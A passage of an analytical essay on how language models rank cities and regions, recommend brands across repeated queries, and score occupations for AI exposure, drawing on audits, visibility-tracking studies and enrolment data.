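He also asked which cities were the most "stupid", and only Gemma 3 tended to reverse its list of intelligent cities. Lucie and PLLuM put Stockholm or Vienna first for practically everything. When he asked for the "applestogliggogistest" city, a word he had made up, all four models supplied a ranking. Some of these rankings therefore reflect little more than a general preference for certain names. GPT-4o-mini seems to do better, since it gave Philadelphia opposite scores for more and less discrimination, but a nonsense question would be easy to add to any future audit.

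Models also differ in how readily they choose a place without good reason. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ten models 100 forced-choice prompts that offered no good reason to prefer one region. On its measure of unjustified preferences, GPT-3.5 scored 9.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.5, though both are old models by now. Training can apparently reduce this tendency.

Rich countries don't win every comparison, either. A country's standing depends on what the user asks, just as a city's rank in a magazine depends on how the magazine weights its criteria. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models had to choose which of two academics to help, for example by sharing a paywalled article. Anthropic's Claude chose the one from the Global South about 80% of the time, perhaps because a request for help makes need seem relevant. It refused to choose in 3.3% of its responses, and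 the order of the names mattered here too. It refused 5.7% of the time when the academic from the Global North came first and 1.0% when that academic came second. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Western industrial countries did well on credibility, but that models associated powerful countries, Western or not, with breaking international law.

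Kerche and colleagues used only English prompts. The entity-based audit compared English, Russian and Chinese prompts and found much the same geographical pattern in all three. It found no sign that the models favoured countries where people speak the language of the prompt. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested 32 multilingual models and found that American answers made up 50% of their output, compared with 26% of the data. The gap was close to zero for Falcon 3 and largest for Grok 4.

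The silicon gaze audit found that GPT-4o-mini ranked São Paulo and other rich states high for "smarter" people and poorer northern states such as Amazonas low. But Lima de Melo and Souza (2026), in *Levados em Consideração*, found little difference between regions when they tested the same model in Portuguese. They gave it sentences about people from Brazil's five regions and asked it to rate how much respect each sentence conveyed, from 1 to 5. The regional averages ranged from 2.75 to 2.85, and the Southeast, which includes São Paulo, had the lowest.

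The language may account for part of the difference, but the task probably matters more. Someone rating the respect in "the person is lazy" can ignore where the person lives, whereas someone forced to choose between two states has no other information to use. The Brazilian result shows that a model can produce a striking map in one task and treat places almost equally in another.

Newer models still distinguish between places when asked. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored Chinese regions on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. In one set of scores, Beijing and Shanghai each got 4.5 for intelligence and 3.5 or less for friendliness, while Inner Mongolia got 3 for intelligence and 4.5 for friendliness. This pattern resembles how people often stereotype the capital and the provinces.

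No full repeat of the silicon gaze audit on a current OpenAI model is available, so its findings may not apply to current models. Regulators face the same problem with other audits. In New York City, the test of an AI recruiting system counts as evidence for up to a year, but *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that a provider can change or retire the underlying model at any time.

### From a private tendency to a published list

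In January 2026, Kerche and colleagues made their GPT-4o-mini rankings public for the first time on a website, inequalities.ai, where anyone can look up a place. The Washington Post built a searchable tool from some of the results, and local editions of the news site Axios reported on their own cities. Chicago came fifth for food but in the bottom ten for friendliness. Axios' *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco* reported that the city ranked first for startups and drug use. Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Antonio* reported that the city ranked first for hospitality, though the model rated people in only eight cities "smellier".

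These articles turned thousands of one-word replies from the model into places on a list, as U.S. News does with its own scores. The list leaves out most of the uncertainty in the replies. A reader who learns that Chicago is in the bottom ten for friendliness can't tell whether the model's answers were heavily or only slightly against it.

British coverage was harsher. Eastern Eye's *ChatGPT labels UK's poorer areas as 'most racist' and 'stupid'* named Bradford, Middlesbrough and Birmingham as the places whose people the chatbot rated most stupid. ChatGPT would probably have refused to tell a user this directly, so the audit and the newspapers exposed people to an insult they would not otherwise have seen. Graham warned in the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* that such labels "can spread quickly and start to shape perceptions". That is plausible,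 but the audit didn't test whether anyone's opinion of Bradford changed.

The places ranked could now see the list, at least for this one model, but there is no documented response from any city government or tourism office in the United States, Britain or Brazil. The articles quote researchers and OpenAI, but no mayors. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents did log the Brazilian results as an incident or hazard, in *ChatGPT Amplifies Regional and Racial Stereotypes in Brazil, Study Finds* (2026). City Nation Place, a trade publication for people who market cities, ran an article on how AI describes them, *Who taught the machine to recognise its place?*, but it was not a response to the audit.

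Fishers announced its second-place ranking from U.S. News, and governments rewrote business rules to climb in *Doing Business*. Officials may have stayed silent about the silicon gaze audit because they thought its results too silly or too insulting to answer. They also had little to gain by acting on them. U.S. News publishes a new list every year, so a city that improves can rise. The audit ran once, on a model that was already out of date when the results appeared, so there would be no later edition to show whether a city had become friendlier.

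## Repeating the same product questions

When Kerche and colleagues repeatedly made GPT-4o-mini choose between two places, it gave the same answer 97% of the time. Shoppers ask looser questions, such as which headphones are best, without saying how many products to name, so the answers can vary far more. Several groups have measured this variation, though most sell such measurements or work with a company that does.

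### Twelve questions, nearly 3,000 answers

Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the audience research company SparkToro, suspected that businesses were wasting money on tools that track their rank in chatbot answers. He tested this in late 2025 with Patrick O'Donnell, co-founder of Gumshoe, which sells such a tool, and they published the results in January 2026. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that 600 volunteers put the same 12 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. The questions asked for recommendations of things such as chef's knives, cancer hospitals and science fiction novels. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, the volunteers ran each question 60 to 100 times per system, for a total of 2,961 runs.

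The same list of names came back less than once in 100 runs, and the same list in the same order came back about once in 1,000. Some answers named two or three options, and others named more than ten. Fishkin concluded that any tool reporting a "ranking position in AI" is "full of baloney".

How often a name appeared varied much less. In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), a recorded talk about the study, Fishkin says ChatGPT named the City of Hope hospital in 69 of 71 answers about cancer care but put it first in only a third of them. On average, the three most-mentioned names for a question appeared in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 73% of Claude's and 68% of Google's. These rates varied widely between questions. The few dominant cloud computing providers came up almost every time, while Google alone named more than 200 different science fiction novels.

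Steady names and unrepeated lists are compatible. Suppose a market has 15 brands, of which five each appear in 90% of answers and ten each appear in 20%, independently of one another. Two answers match only if they agree about all 15. They agree about a common brand with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and about a rare one with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. The chance of a complete match is

0.82⁵ × 0.68¹⁰ ≈ 0.008

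The lists would match less than 1% of the time even though each brand's chances stayed the same. The widely reported figure is therefore poor evidence that chatbots have no stable preferences.

Fishkin also doubted that one fixed question could represent real users, who word their questions differently. He had 142 people write a prompt asking for headphones for a relative who travels. The prompts had an average similarity of only 0.081, on a measure where 1 means the same meaning. Gumshoe ran them through several models and collected 994 answers. Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each still appeared in 55 to 77% of the answers. A similar test on design agencies for a coffee shop gave much lower percentages, probably because there are thousands of agencies.

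The volunteers used their own accounts and normal settings, so the variation in the main study includes any personalisation as well as chance. City of Hope still came up for almost everyone, which makes that result more impressive. But the volunteers pasted in a fixed question and did not describe their own circumstances. The recommended headphones changed when the purpose changed from travel to gaming or podcasting.

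Gumshoe had an obvious interest in the finding that visibility is measurable. The night before the talk, SparkToro had released a feature that suggests questions for tracking tools, which gave it a smaller interest in the same finding. But Fishkin had expected to find that tracking was pointless, and the team published its raw data.

### Visibility share and its margin of error

The steadier quantity in the study is the visibility share. If a brand appears in *k* of *n* runs, its measured share is *s* = *k*/*n*, and the usual 95% margin of error is

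margin = 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

If a brand appears in 55 of 100 runs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so its true share probably lies between roughly 45% and 65%. If it appears in 45 of 100 runs the next month, the 10-point drop may be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference between the two months is about 14 points. To detect a change from 40% to 45%, the company would need about 750 runs in each month.

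Gumshoe's published guidance gives similar numbers. Asking seven models ten questions, each in seven phrasings, produces 490 answers and a margin of about 5 points. Repeating the exercise 20 times reduces the margin to about 1 point. The formula above gives almost the same margins for a brand with a 50% share, which suggests that Gumshoe treats every answer as an independent draw.

Repeating the same questions makes the result look more certain than it is. Twenty more rounds of the same ten questions don't show how the brand would do on an eleventh. The result also depends on which questions are chosen, as the subtitle of *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) suggests, "Prompt Corpora Define the Answer Market". A running shoe company could have a high share on questions about marathons and a low one on questions about bad knees, so its overall share depends on how many of each the vendor asks.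 An average across seven models also may not match what users of any one of them see.

Tables of websites have the same weakness as tables of brands. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026), who works for the visibility firm IQRush, put 200 questions about running gear to OpenAI's SearchGPT. Tom's Guide received 9.5% of the citations (95% interval about 5.5 to 12.5%) and Runner's World 6.0% (about 4 to 8%). Sielinski concludes that the sample can't show which site is ahead. He is right, because the combined margin of error is about 4 points, slightly more than the 3.5-point gap. Overlapping intervals alone would not be enough to show this. He also found that ranks were unstable among all the frequently cited sites, including those at the top.

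Stake found the same crowding in the middle of the law school list. A visibility table can just as easily rank brands by chance differences, and the next month's table may put the same brands in a different order.

### Chance or change?

A brand's absence from today's answer could be bad luck, or the model or the web could have changed overnight. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, tried to separate the two. They put German-language questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and the search chatbot Perplexity from servers in Switzerland, once a day for about 45 days. Then they repeated the questions up to ten times within a short period. To compare two answers, they used the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of items that both answers contain by the number that at least one contains:

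*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two answers name five brands each and share three, they contain seven different brands between them, so the index is 3/7, or 0.43. The averages were:

| Topic | Cited sites, consecutive days | Cited sites, within 24 hours | Brands, consecutive days | Brands, within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Sporting goods | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
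| Telecommunications | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

Answers from the same day differed at least as much as answers from consecutive days, so most of the daily variation was chance. This is evidence that chatbots have a stable ranking, because the underlying shares seem to have moved little from one day to the next. Brands overlapped even less within a day than between days. Drift can't explain that, so the two collections must have differed in some other way.

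The low scores also exaggerate the turnover. If two lists of 20 sites have ten in common, the index is only 10/30, or 0.33, although half of each list is the same. Schulte and colleagues nevertheless interpret an index of 0.35 as meaning that about 65% of sources change overnight. Some of the questions also didn't ask for a recommendation. One of the eight on running shoes was "What is the 80% rule in running?" When one answer to a question named brands and another named none, the pair scored zero.

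Schulte and colleagues mainly advise running each question at least seven times a day to track brands, or eight to track sources, and averaging the results over two to four weeks. They also recommend asking many different questions and judging each chatbot against its own baseline. Seven runs alone are far too few. For a brand that appears in half of all answers, the calculated margin of error is 37 percentage points. Schulte and colleagues report a smaller error, presumably because their average includes many brands that hardly ever appear. Seven runs a day for four weeks make 196 runs, which reduces the margin to 7 points.

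Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, state that each question must be run at least twice on each occasion to tell chance from change. If a question is run once on Monday and once on Tuesday, a difference between the answers could come from either chance or a change over time. A second run on Monday shows how much answers differ when no time has passed.

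Over longer periods, brands seem to stay in chatbot answers longer than cited sources do. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), by the tracking firm Ranqo, followed 102 brands on five systems. In answers to questions that didn't name them, most brands that did nothing to improve their visibility kept it, though it declined slowly on ChatGPT and Perplexity. The search analytics firm SISTRIX found in April 2026 that ChatGPT replaced 74% of its cited sources each week.

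### How far different chatbots agree

If ChatGPT and Gemini favoured entirely different brands, a company could infer little about its standing with one from its standing with the other. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Mahe Chen, Kaiwen Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity. Any two systems named the same brand 76 to 81% of the time when the questions concerned well-known brands, and 71 to 76% of the time for niche brands. The models are now old, and some questions made agreement easy. For example, the systems could agree on an answer to "What is the best-known camera brand?" without agreeing on which camera to buy.

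The sites the systems cited overlapped much less. On consumer electronics, the sites that ChatGPT cited and those that Perplexity cited had a Jaccard index of 0.088. The closest pair, Claude and Perplexity, reached 0.200. A newer study, *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), also reports extremely low overlap between the citations of four systems given the same prompt. When a question was translated, ChatGPT cited almost entirely different sites, though the brands it named changed much less.

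Chatbots could name the same brands even when they draw on different pages because they learned similar associations in training, or because most review sites praise the same few products. Either way, a brand's standing depends on more than a handful of pages.

Differences between chatbots are also hard to distinguish from variation in one chatbot's answers. Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* repeated product questions to ChatGPT and Google AI Mode. ChatGPT's answers to the same question overlapped with an average Jaccard index of only 0.278, and the study found more overlap between ChatGPT's answers and Google's than among ChatGPT's own.

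Replies from two different systems can match more often than two replies from the same system if one system is steadier than the other. Suppose Google always picks Sony, while ChatGPT picks Sony 60% of the time and otherwise chooses among many brands. A reply from each will match about 60% of the time, but two replies from ChatGPT will both be Sony only 36% of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *Are all LLMs the same* found that lists of 100 historical events were slightly more alike when they came from the same system, which is the usual pattern. Two lists by ChatGPT had 18 events in common on average, and a list by ChatGPT and one by Gemini had 14.

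### Big brands and independent reviews

Mahe Chen and colleagues sorted cited websites into three types: *brand* sites belonging to manufacturers and retailers, *social* sites such as Reddit and YouTube, and *earned* media, meaning independent reviews, news and similar pages. For consumer electronics in the United States, 92% of ChatGPT's citations were earned media, compared with about 52% of Google's ordinary search results. For cars, the figures were 82% and 45%. ChatGPT hardly ever cited social sites, but Perplexity often cited YouTube, and Gemini cited more brand sites than the others.

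A preference for independent reviews could make recommendations harder to manipulate than results based on companies' own pages. But a site classified as independent may still earn commission on the products it reviews. The classification relied partly on a language model and didn't test whether the reviews were honest.

The same researchers looked for a bias towards big brands by asking ChatGPT and Perplexity 50 questions about cola and other soft drinks. Of the 986 brand mentions, 62% were of brands the researchers had listed as major, 9% were of brands listed as niche, and the rest were of unlisted brands. Coca-Cola alone got 185. The choice of questions explains much of the major brands' lead. Some asked for the best-selling soda in the world or for classic brands that everyone knows, and a small craft soda would be a wrong answer to those. A fairer test would ask for a good cola and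 compare the answers with blind tastings.

Ranqo's data are better evidence that fame matters, since they cover many more brands. At the start of the study, a brand's visibility depended mainly on its stature. A self-fulfilling prophecy would need this pattern, but ordinary popularity would also produce it. Famous brands may be famous because they are good, and the chatbots may only be repeating what people already think.

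### Names in the first search

The brands ChatGPT recommends may vary less than its sources because the model often names brands before it has fetched a page. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, examined 60 conversations by reading the data that ChatGPT sends to the user's browser. Rijo (2026), in *Brands named in ChatGPT's own query win mentions 33x more often*, describes one of these conversations, in which Mohanadasan asked for the best AI note-taking app without naming any product. ChatGPT's first search query listed Granola, Notion AI, Otter and four others. It then ran nine more searches, each limited to one vendor's website.

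In most of the conversations he checked, the first search already contained brands he hadn't typed, so they can't have come from an earlier search. Brands named in ChatGPT's searches reached the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the retrieved pages.

This correlation doesn't show that appearing in the retrieved pages helped a brand, since the model may have been likely to name it anyway. The comparison is also lopsided, because the pages can mention hundreds of brands and an answer has room for only a few. If the pages mentioned 300 brands and ChatGPT picked six at random, each would have a 2% chance. To test whether appearing in the pages helps, an experiment would have to add or remove a brand and check whether the answer changed.

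The sample is small. Every conversation came from one paid account in Dubai over two days in July, and Mohanadasan treats the percentages as rough indications. When he repeated three of the questions, the first search for language-learning apps included five of the same six names. The search for accounting software named one vendor instead of six, and the search for web hosting named no vendors and went to a review site instead.

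Amplifying's figures fit the idea that learned associations influence recommendations more steadily than web search results do. Answers that ChatGPT gave from its training data overlapped by 31% on average, compared with 14% for answers based on a web search. But ChatGPT may search more often when asked about products that change quickly, and those answers would probably vary more even without a search.

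### Are visibility tables the real ranking?

A name's position in a single chatbot answer is not a fixed rank. A patient who sees City of Hope in third place learns nothing from its position, and another patient may see it first. Fishkin recommends asking ten times before trusting a list, which few people will do. A column in Search Engine Land argues that the variation isn't just luck. It says City of Hope appears in 97% of answers because many sources support its relevance, and that names come and go when the model has less confidence in them. Fishkin's data can't confirm that explanation, but a name can have a stable probability of appearing even if chance decides each answer.

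Tracking firms turn those probabilities into figures that companies can monitor. In his talk, Fishkin showed a Gumshoe table in which SparkToro appeared in about 69% of Google's AI answers about research tools for solo marketers, alongside its competitors' percentages. This is commensuration, since the table reduces hundreds of differently worded answers to one number per company. Ahrefs, a search analytics firm, tracks hundreds of millions of prompts, according to Detailed, whose author works there.

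Much like a law school dean with a copy of U.S. News, a manager with such a table can see which rivals are ahead, set a target and ask why the company fell. Even a single answer can cause concern. Marketing agencies told Fishkin that people send them a screenshot of one ChatGPT answer as proof that the agency "doesn't show up in AI", and that this sometimes convinces the agency.

But U.S. News also reaches applicants, who know that other applicants and employers have read it. Customers seldom see a visibility table, only the individual chatbot answers that the tracking firm has tried to summarise. U.S. News uses one list to guide applicants and put pressure on deans, whereas here the chatbot guides customers and the tracking firm puts pressure on companies. In this respect the tables are more like television ratings, which broadcasters buy and most viewers never look at. They can make companies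 adapt, but they can't give a product public prestige unless someone publishes them.

Each vendor also chooses its own questions, models and number of runs, so a company could lead one vendor's table and trail in another's without either vendor making a mistake. No vendor is as dominant as U.S. News is in law school rankings, and companies can pick the table that ranks them highest.

It is uncertain how well any table reflects what real users see. Fishkin points out that tracking tools often ask for the top five or top ten products, whereas people rarely specify a number. Many tools may also query models through the API, and it is unclear whether that gives the same answers as the apps. His headphone test suggests that wording matters less than one might fear, provided that the vendor's question has the same purpose as the users' questions. Otherwise, a company can rise in the table without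 appearing in more of the answers its customers get.

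## Occupations scored by a language model

Published AI exposure scores are the same for every reader, unlike a chatbot's product recommendations. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, had a language model score American occupations for AI exposure and put the results on a public map. Software developers scored 9 out of 10, and that autumn far fewer Americans enrolled in computing courses. The timing alone does not show that the scores caused the drop in enrollment.

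### How the map scored jobs

Karpathy's *US Job Market Visualizer* shows 342 occupations, covering 143 million jobs. Each occupation is a rectangle whose area shows how many people work in it. The occupation descriptions come from a careers handbook by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). A program sent each description to Gemini Flash, a Google model, and asked for a score from 0 to 10 with two or three sentences of explanation.

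The instructions defined exposure as how much AI will reshape an occupation. This included both tasks that AI takes over and gains in productivity that leave fewer workers needed. The main test was whether the work is digital. If someone could do the whole job on a computer at home, the model had to treat its exposure as 7 or more, even if current AI couldn't handle every part of it. The instructions also gave examples for each range:

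| Score | Kind of work | Examples in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Almost entirely physical | Roofer, commercial diver |
| 2–3 | Mostly physical or interpersonal | Electrician, dental hygienist |
| 4–5 | A mix of physical and knowledge work | Registered nurse, police officer |
| 6–7 | Mostly knowledge work | Teacher, accountant |
| 8–9 | Almost entirely on a computer | Software developer, paralegal |
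| 10 | Routine and fully digital | Data entry clerk, telemarketer |

The instructions therefore already contained some of the results. *An OpenAI cofounder 'vibe coded' an analysis* (Ma, 2026) reports that software developers and paralegals got 9 and roofers got 1, the same scores the instructions gave them as examples. The model didn't copy every example, since it gave accountants an 8. But the broad pattern, with office work at the top and manual work at the bottom, follows from the rule about digital jobs.

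The average score, weighted by employment, was 4.9. Occupations paying more than $100,000 a year averaged 6.7, and those paying less than $35,000 averaged 3.4. The Centre for Social and Economic Progress (CSEP), an Indian think tank, calculated in *Which Jobs are at Risk From AI?* that 34.3% of the jobs, or about 49 million, were in occupations scoring 7 or more.

### Withdrawal and copies

The map spread quickly online, and many people took it as a forecast of doom for office workers. Karpathy removed it the same weekend. He called it a two-hour Saturday morning project that people had "wildly misinterpreted". According to Futurism's *Layoff Vibes*, he added that the model had scored how digital each job was, and that this had no bearing on what would happen.

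Karpathy's own wording may have contributed to the misunderstanding. A copy of the code kept by the GitHub user dnet5, titled *AI Exposure of the US Job Market*, seems to preserve his original description, in which he promised to analyse how "susceptible" every occupation was to AI and automation. When he restored the project, he gave it a more neutral title and said it was not "a serious economic publication". He also warns on the new page that a high score doesn't predict that a job will disappear.

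By then the scores were available outside his website. Readers could still find an archived version, and another GitHub user, kchen023, published a copy with a second set of scores for exposure to robots. The CSEP article's author built a tool that lets people look up the score for their own job title.

Karpathy's restored code also includes a single file with all 342 scores and explanations, meant to be pasted into a language model. A student who pastes in the file and asks for career advice will get an answer based partly on another model's rough estimates. Chatbots could also get the scores through retrieval or training, and would then repeat them even if nothing about the jobs had changed.

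### What an exposure score leaves out

The scores leave out demand, regulation and how employers redesign jobs, as both Karpathy's page and CSEP point out. Demand can reverse the effect on employment. Suppose AI lets 90 developers do the work of 100, and the price of software falls by 10% as a result. If customers then buy 15% more software, firms need 90 × 1.15 = 103.5 developers. If customers buy only 4% more, firms need 93.6, but the exposure score would be the same in both cases.

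Regulation can keep people in jobs that AI could largely do. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), published by OpenAI, gives the example of court reporters, who are among the five most exposed occupations on some measures. Most American jurisdictions require a person to certify each transcript. Changes in what a job involves are harder to capture in one number, because an average across tasks doesn't show which ones AI takes over. A teacher who no longer plans lessons or grades homework still has a class to teach, and may have more time for it.

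Richmond calls exposure alone "too blunt" and also asks whether the work still needs a person and whether lower prices would raise demand enough to preserve jobs. Based on the answers, 18% of American jobs are at relatively high risk of automation in the short term. Another 24% are in occupations that will still need people but perhaps fewer, 12% are in occupations that could grow, and 46% are likely to change less. By these estimates, only about a third of the jobs facing substantial change are at high risk of automation.

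OpenAI's framework uses two model-generated scores to correct a third. Richmond used versions of GPT-5.4 to judge whether each occupation needs a person and how demand would respond to lower prices, and describes the demand estimates as rough. The framework's categories also did not match changes in unemployment between early 2024 and early 2026. Unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points among people in the high-risk occupations and by 0.6 points among those in the occupations expected to change least. Richmond says the categories are not forecasts of job losses, and effects could still appear later.

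### Scoring what people actually do with AI

Language models helped score occupations before Karpathy's map. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 judge work tasks. A task scored 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it took, 0.5 if that would require additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with four equally long tasks scored 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 would average 0.625.

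Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, published in the same month as Karpathy's map, combines these scores with records of how people use Claude. A task counts only if it appears often enough in work-related use. It gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. If people automate the first of the four tasks, get help with the second and don't use Claude for the others, the occupation's *observed exposure* is about (1 + 0.5) / 4, or 37.5%.

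Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematics, but observed exposure in that category was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. Bartenders and cooks were among the 30% of workers with none. Anthropic can update the measure as people's habits change, but it covers only Claude, which programmers use heavily.

Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. It found that people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a job in a highly exposed occupation than in 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant. Those who didn't start such jobs may have stayed in their old ones or gone back to college. Anthropic also cites an earlier study that classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. Ten years later, most of those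 jobs had seen healthy employment growth.

### Did the scores reduce computing enrolment?

The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science fell 12.4% at four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges in fall 2026. Total undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6%, and health majors at four-year colleges grew 6.2%. The press linked the decline in computing to AI. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026), for example, cited "AI-driven uncertainty in tech fields".

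The decline in computing began before Karpathy published his map, although a move from computing to health is what one would expect if students were following the exposure scores. *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (National Student Clearinghouse, 2026) shows that computing enrolment fell at every type of institution in fall 2025, and that enrolment at four-year colleges was 8.4% lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier. Most students counted that spring had probably enrolled before March. Stanford awarded almost 14% fewer computer science degrees in 2026, according to *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* (Bensen, 2026), and those graduates would have chosen their major well before the map appeared.

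The decline did become steeper. Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* gives a fall of 8.1% at four-year universities for the 2025–26 school year, about four points less than the fall that followed. The map could have contributed to the difference, but so could several other causes:

- Entry-level jobs became harder to find. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that hiring of new software developers had slowed and job postings had dropped. Students may have responded to the lack of jobs, whether or not AI caused it.
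- Students moved to related subjects. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing landscape of postsecondary education* counted nearly 80,000 students in data science and data analytics by fall 2025, and colleges were also adding AI majors.
- More students left. Among bachelor's students in the ten largest fields who started in fall 2024, those in computer science were the least likely to be in college a year later, at 85.0%.
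- College became harder to afford, and the government limited federal loans for graduate students. This may help explain the 10.4% fall in graduate computing, but not why graduate health programs grew.
- A long boom may have run its course. At the University of Tennessee, computer science grew from 291 undergraduates in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then lost 17% in a year, according to MarketWatch (2026).

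General fear of AI could also have put students off, even without a score. Wonkhe's *Careers services can help students avoid making decisions based on AI fears* describes a survey in which one in ten students had already changed their career path because of AI. The news, their parents or their own use of ChatGPT could have prompted the change.

Because the whole country could see Karpathy's map at once, there is no obvious group of unaffected students for comparison. A researcher could instead use the randomness in the scores, since a model might give an occupation 7 on one run and 8 on the next. The researcher could repeat Karpathy's instructions 100 times, find occupations with the same average score, and check whether students' interest fell more in those with a higher published score. Like the study of Yelp's half-stars, this would compare things that are nearly the same but have different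 published ratings. With only 342 occupations, and many majors that lead to several of them, this method would probably detect only a large effect.

### Telling people their risk

Experiments can separate the effect of a score from the state of the job market by giving the score to only some people. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner did this with 3,012 workers in Germany in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared (*Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, 2023). They told a randomly chosen group what percentage of their occupation's core tasks a computer or machine could already do. The percentages came from a public database in which experts, not a language model, had judged each task.

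Most respondents (67.5%) had guessed too low. Among workers in occupations where machines could do at least half the core tasks, those who saw the figure put their chance of taking further training within two years 4.6 percentage points higher than the comparison group's 37.6%. They also put their chance of retraining for a different occupation 5.2 points higher. Workers in less automatable occupations hardly changed their plans.

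This is good evidence that a published number can change what people intend to do, but weaker evidence about what they will do, because it is easy to say that one might retrain. The survey also offered information about training programs and how to pay for them, and people who had seen their figure were no more likely than the others to ask for it. Many cited money, time or lack of support from their employer as obstacles.

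Young people have fewer such obstacles because they haven't yet trained for an occupation. Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026), in *Generative AI and Career Choices*, asked more than 7,000 Swiss adolescents aged about 15 to choose between pairs of invented training programs. The programs differed in salary, opportunities for further education, the share of daily tasks done with generative AI, and the risk that technology would completely replace the occupation within five years. The adolescents generally disliked working with AI, girls more than boys, but they welcomed somewhat more of it as long as use stayed moderate and the risk of replacement didn't rise.

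Karpathy's instructions combined replacement and assistance in one exposure score, so a 9 could describe a job that AI will take over or one in which people will use AI all day. A 15-year-old who thinks a 9 means replacement may reject an occupation that she would have accepted if she had thought it meant assistance.

*This time it's different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2025) compared searches for apprenticeships in Switzerland before and after the launch of ChatGPT, and found that young people moved away from occupations exposed to generative AI. Swissinfo reports that the study used millions of searches on the country's main careers platform, and that interest in manual and routine jobs, the traditional candidates for automation, fell by only 3%. A search is closer to a real decision than a survey answer, but it does not commit anyone to an apprenticeship. The result also shows that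 young people can react to AI without a score, which makes it even harder to attribute the fall in American enrolment to Karpathy's map.

The registered trial *Career Choices under Incomplete Information* comes closest to the missing test. It is designed to give randomly chosen students in Germany information about AI exposure and demand for workers in their field, then link their answers to official records of the jobs they get. The trial runs until 2031.

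### When a warning defeats itself

Even if exposure scores do put students off, their reaction could make the warning false, which would make it a *self-defeating prophecy*. If students avoid programming because they expect few jobs, programmers become scarce and employers have to pay them more. Law schools' ranks could come true because good applicants attracted more good applicants, but each person who leaves an occupation makes it more attractive to those who stay.

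The economist Richard Freeman described a cycle of this kind in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). Students choose engineering when starting salaries are high, but take about four years to graduate. By then so many others have made the same choice that salaries fall, and the next students stay away. Suppose a 1% shortage of graduates raises starting salaries by *s*%, and a 1% rise in salaries attracts *r*% more students. Then

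next gap in entrants = −(*r* × *s*) × current gap in entrants

where the gap is the percentage above or below normal. Suppose a frightening score reduces entry by 20% in one year, with *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 1.6:

| Year | Entrants compared with normal | Starting salaries compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20.0% | 0% |
| 4 | +16.0% | +10.0% |
| 8 | −12.8% | −8.0% |
| 12 | +10.2% | +6.4% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a single scare could produce swings that last for more than a decade. The swings shrink because *r* × *s* is less than 1, and would grow if it were more than 1. They would also be smaller if students looked ahead instead of relying on current salaries. *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), by Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen, found some evidence that engineering students do look ahead.

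The cobweb model suggests another explanation for the present decline. Years of high salaries drew students into computing, and a surplus of graduates would have weakened the market for beginners even without AI. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes this kind of boom and bust. If colleges now shrink those departments, they may have too few places when students want to return, which would prolong any shortage of graduates.

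The model also assumes that demand for programmers stays the same. If AI reduced demand by 20% and 20% fewer students entered the field, the smaller class would match the number of jobs and salaries would not change. The students who chose other fields would have chosen sensibly, and the warning would have been neither self-fulfilling nor self-defeating.

Employers who can't find enough graduates may raise salaries, as Freeman's model assumes. But Gschwendt and colleagues warn that a shortage of willing workers could also lead firms to invest more in automation or move work abroad. In that case, students who avoided programming for fear of AI would have hastened the change they feared. Most students who entered college in fall 2026 will graduate in 2030, so starting salaries before then can't show how employers responded to their smaller numbers.

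## Experiments on rewriting pages for generative search

A website owner can rewrite a page and check whether a chatbot cites it more often, and researchers have run dozens of experiments of this kind since 2023. Roofers have no such control over the careers handbook that led Gemini Flash to score roofing so low. The experiments are mainly relevant to the fifth condition, that changes made by those being ranked affect later answers.

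### The first experiment

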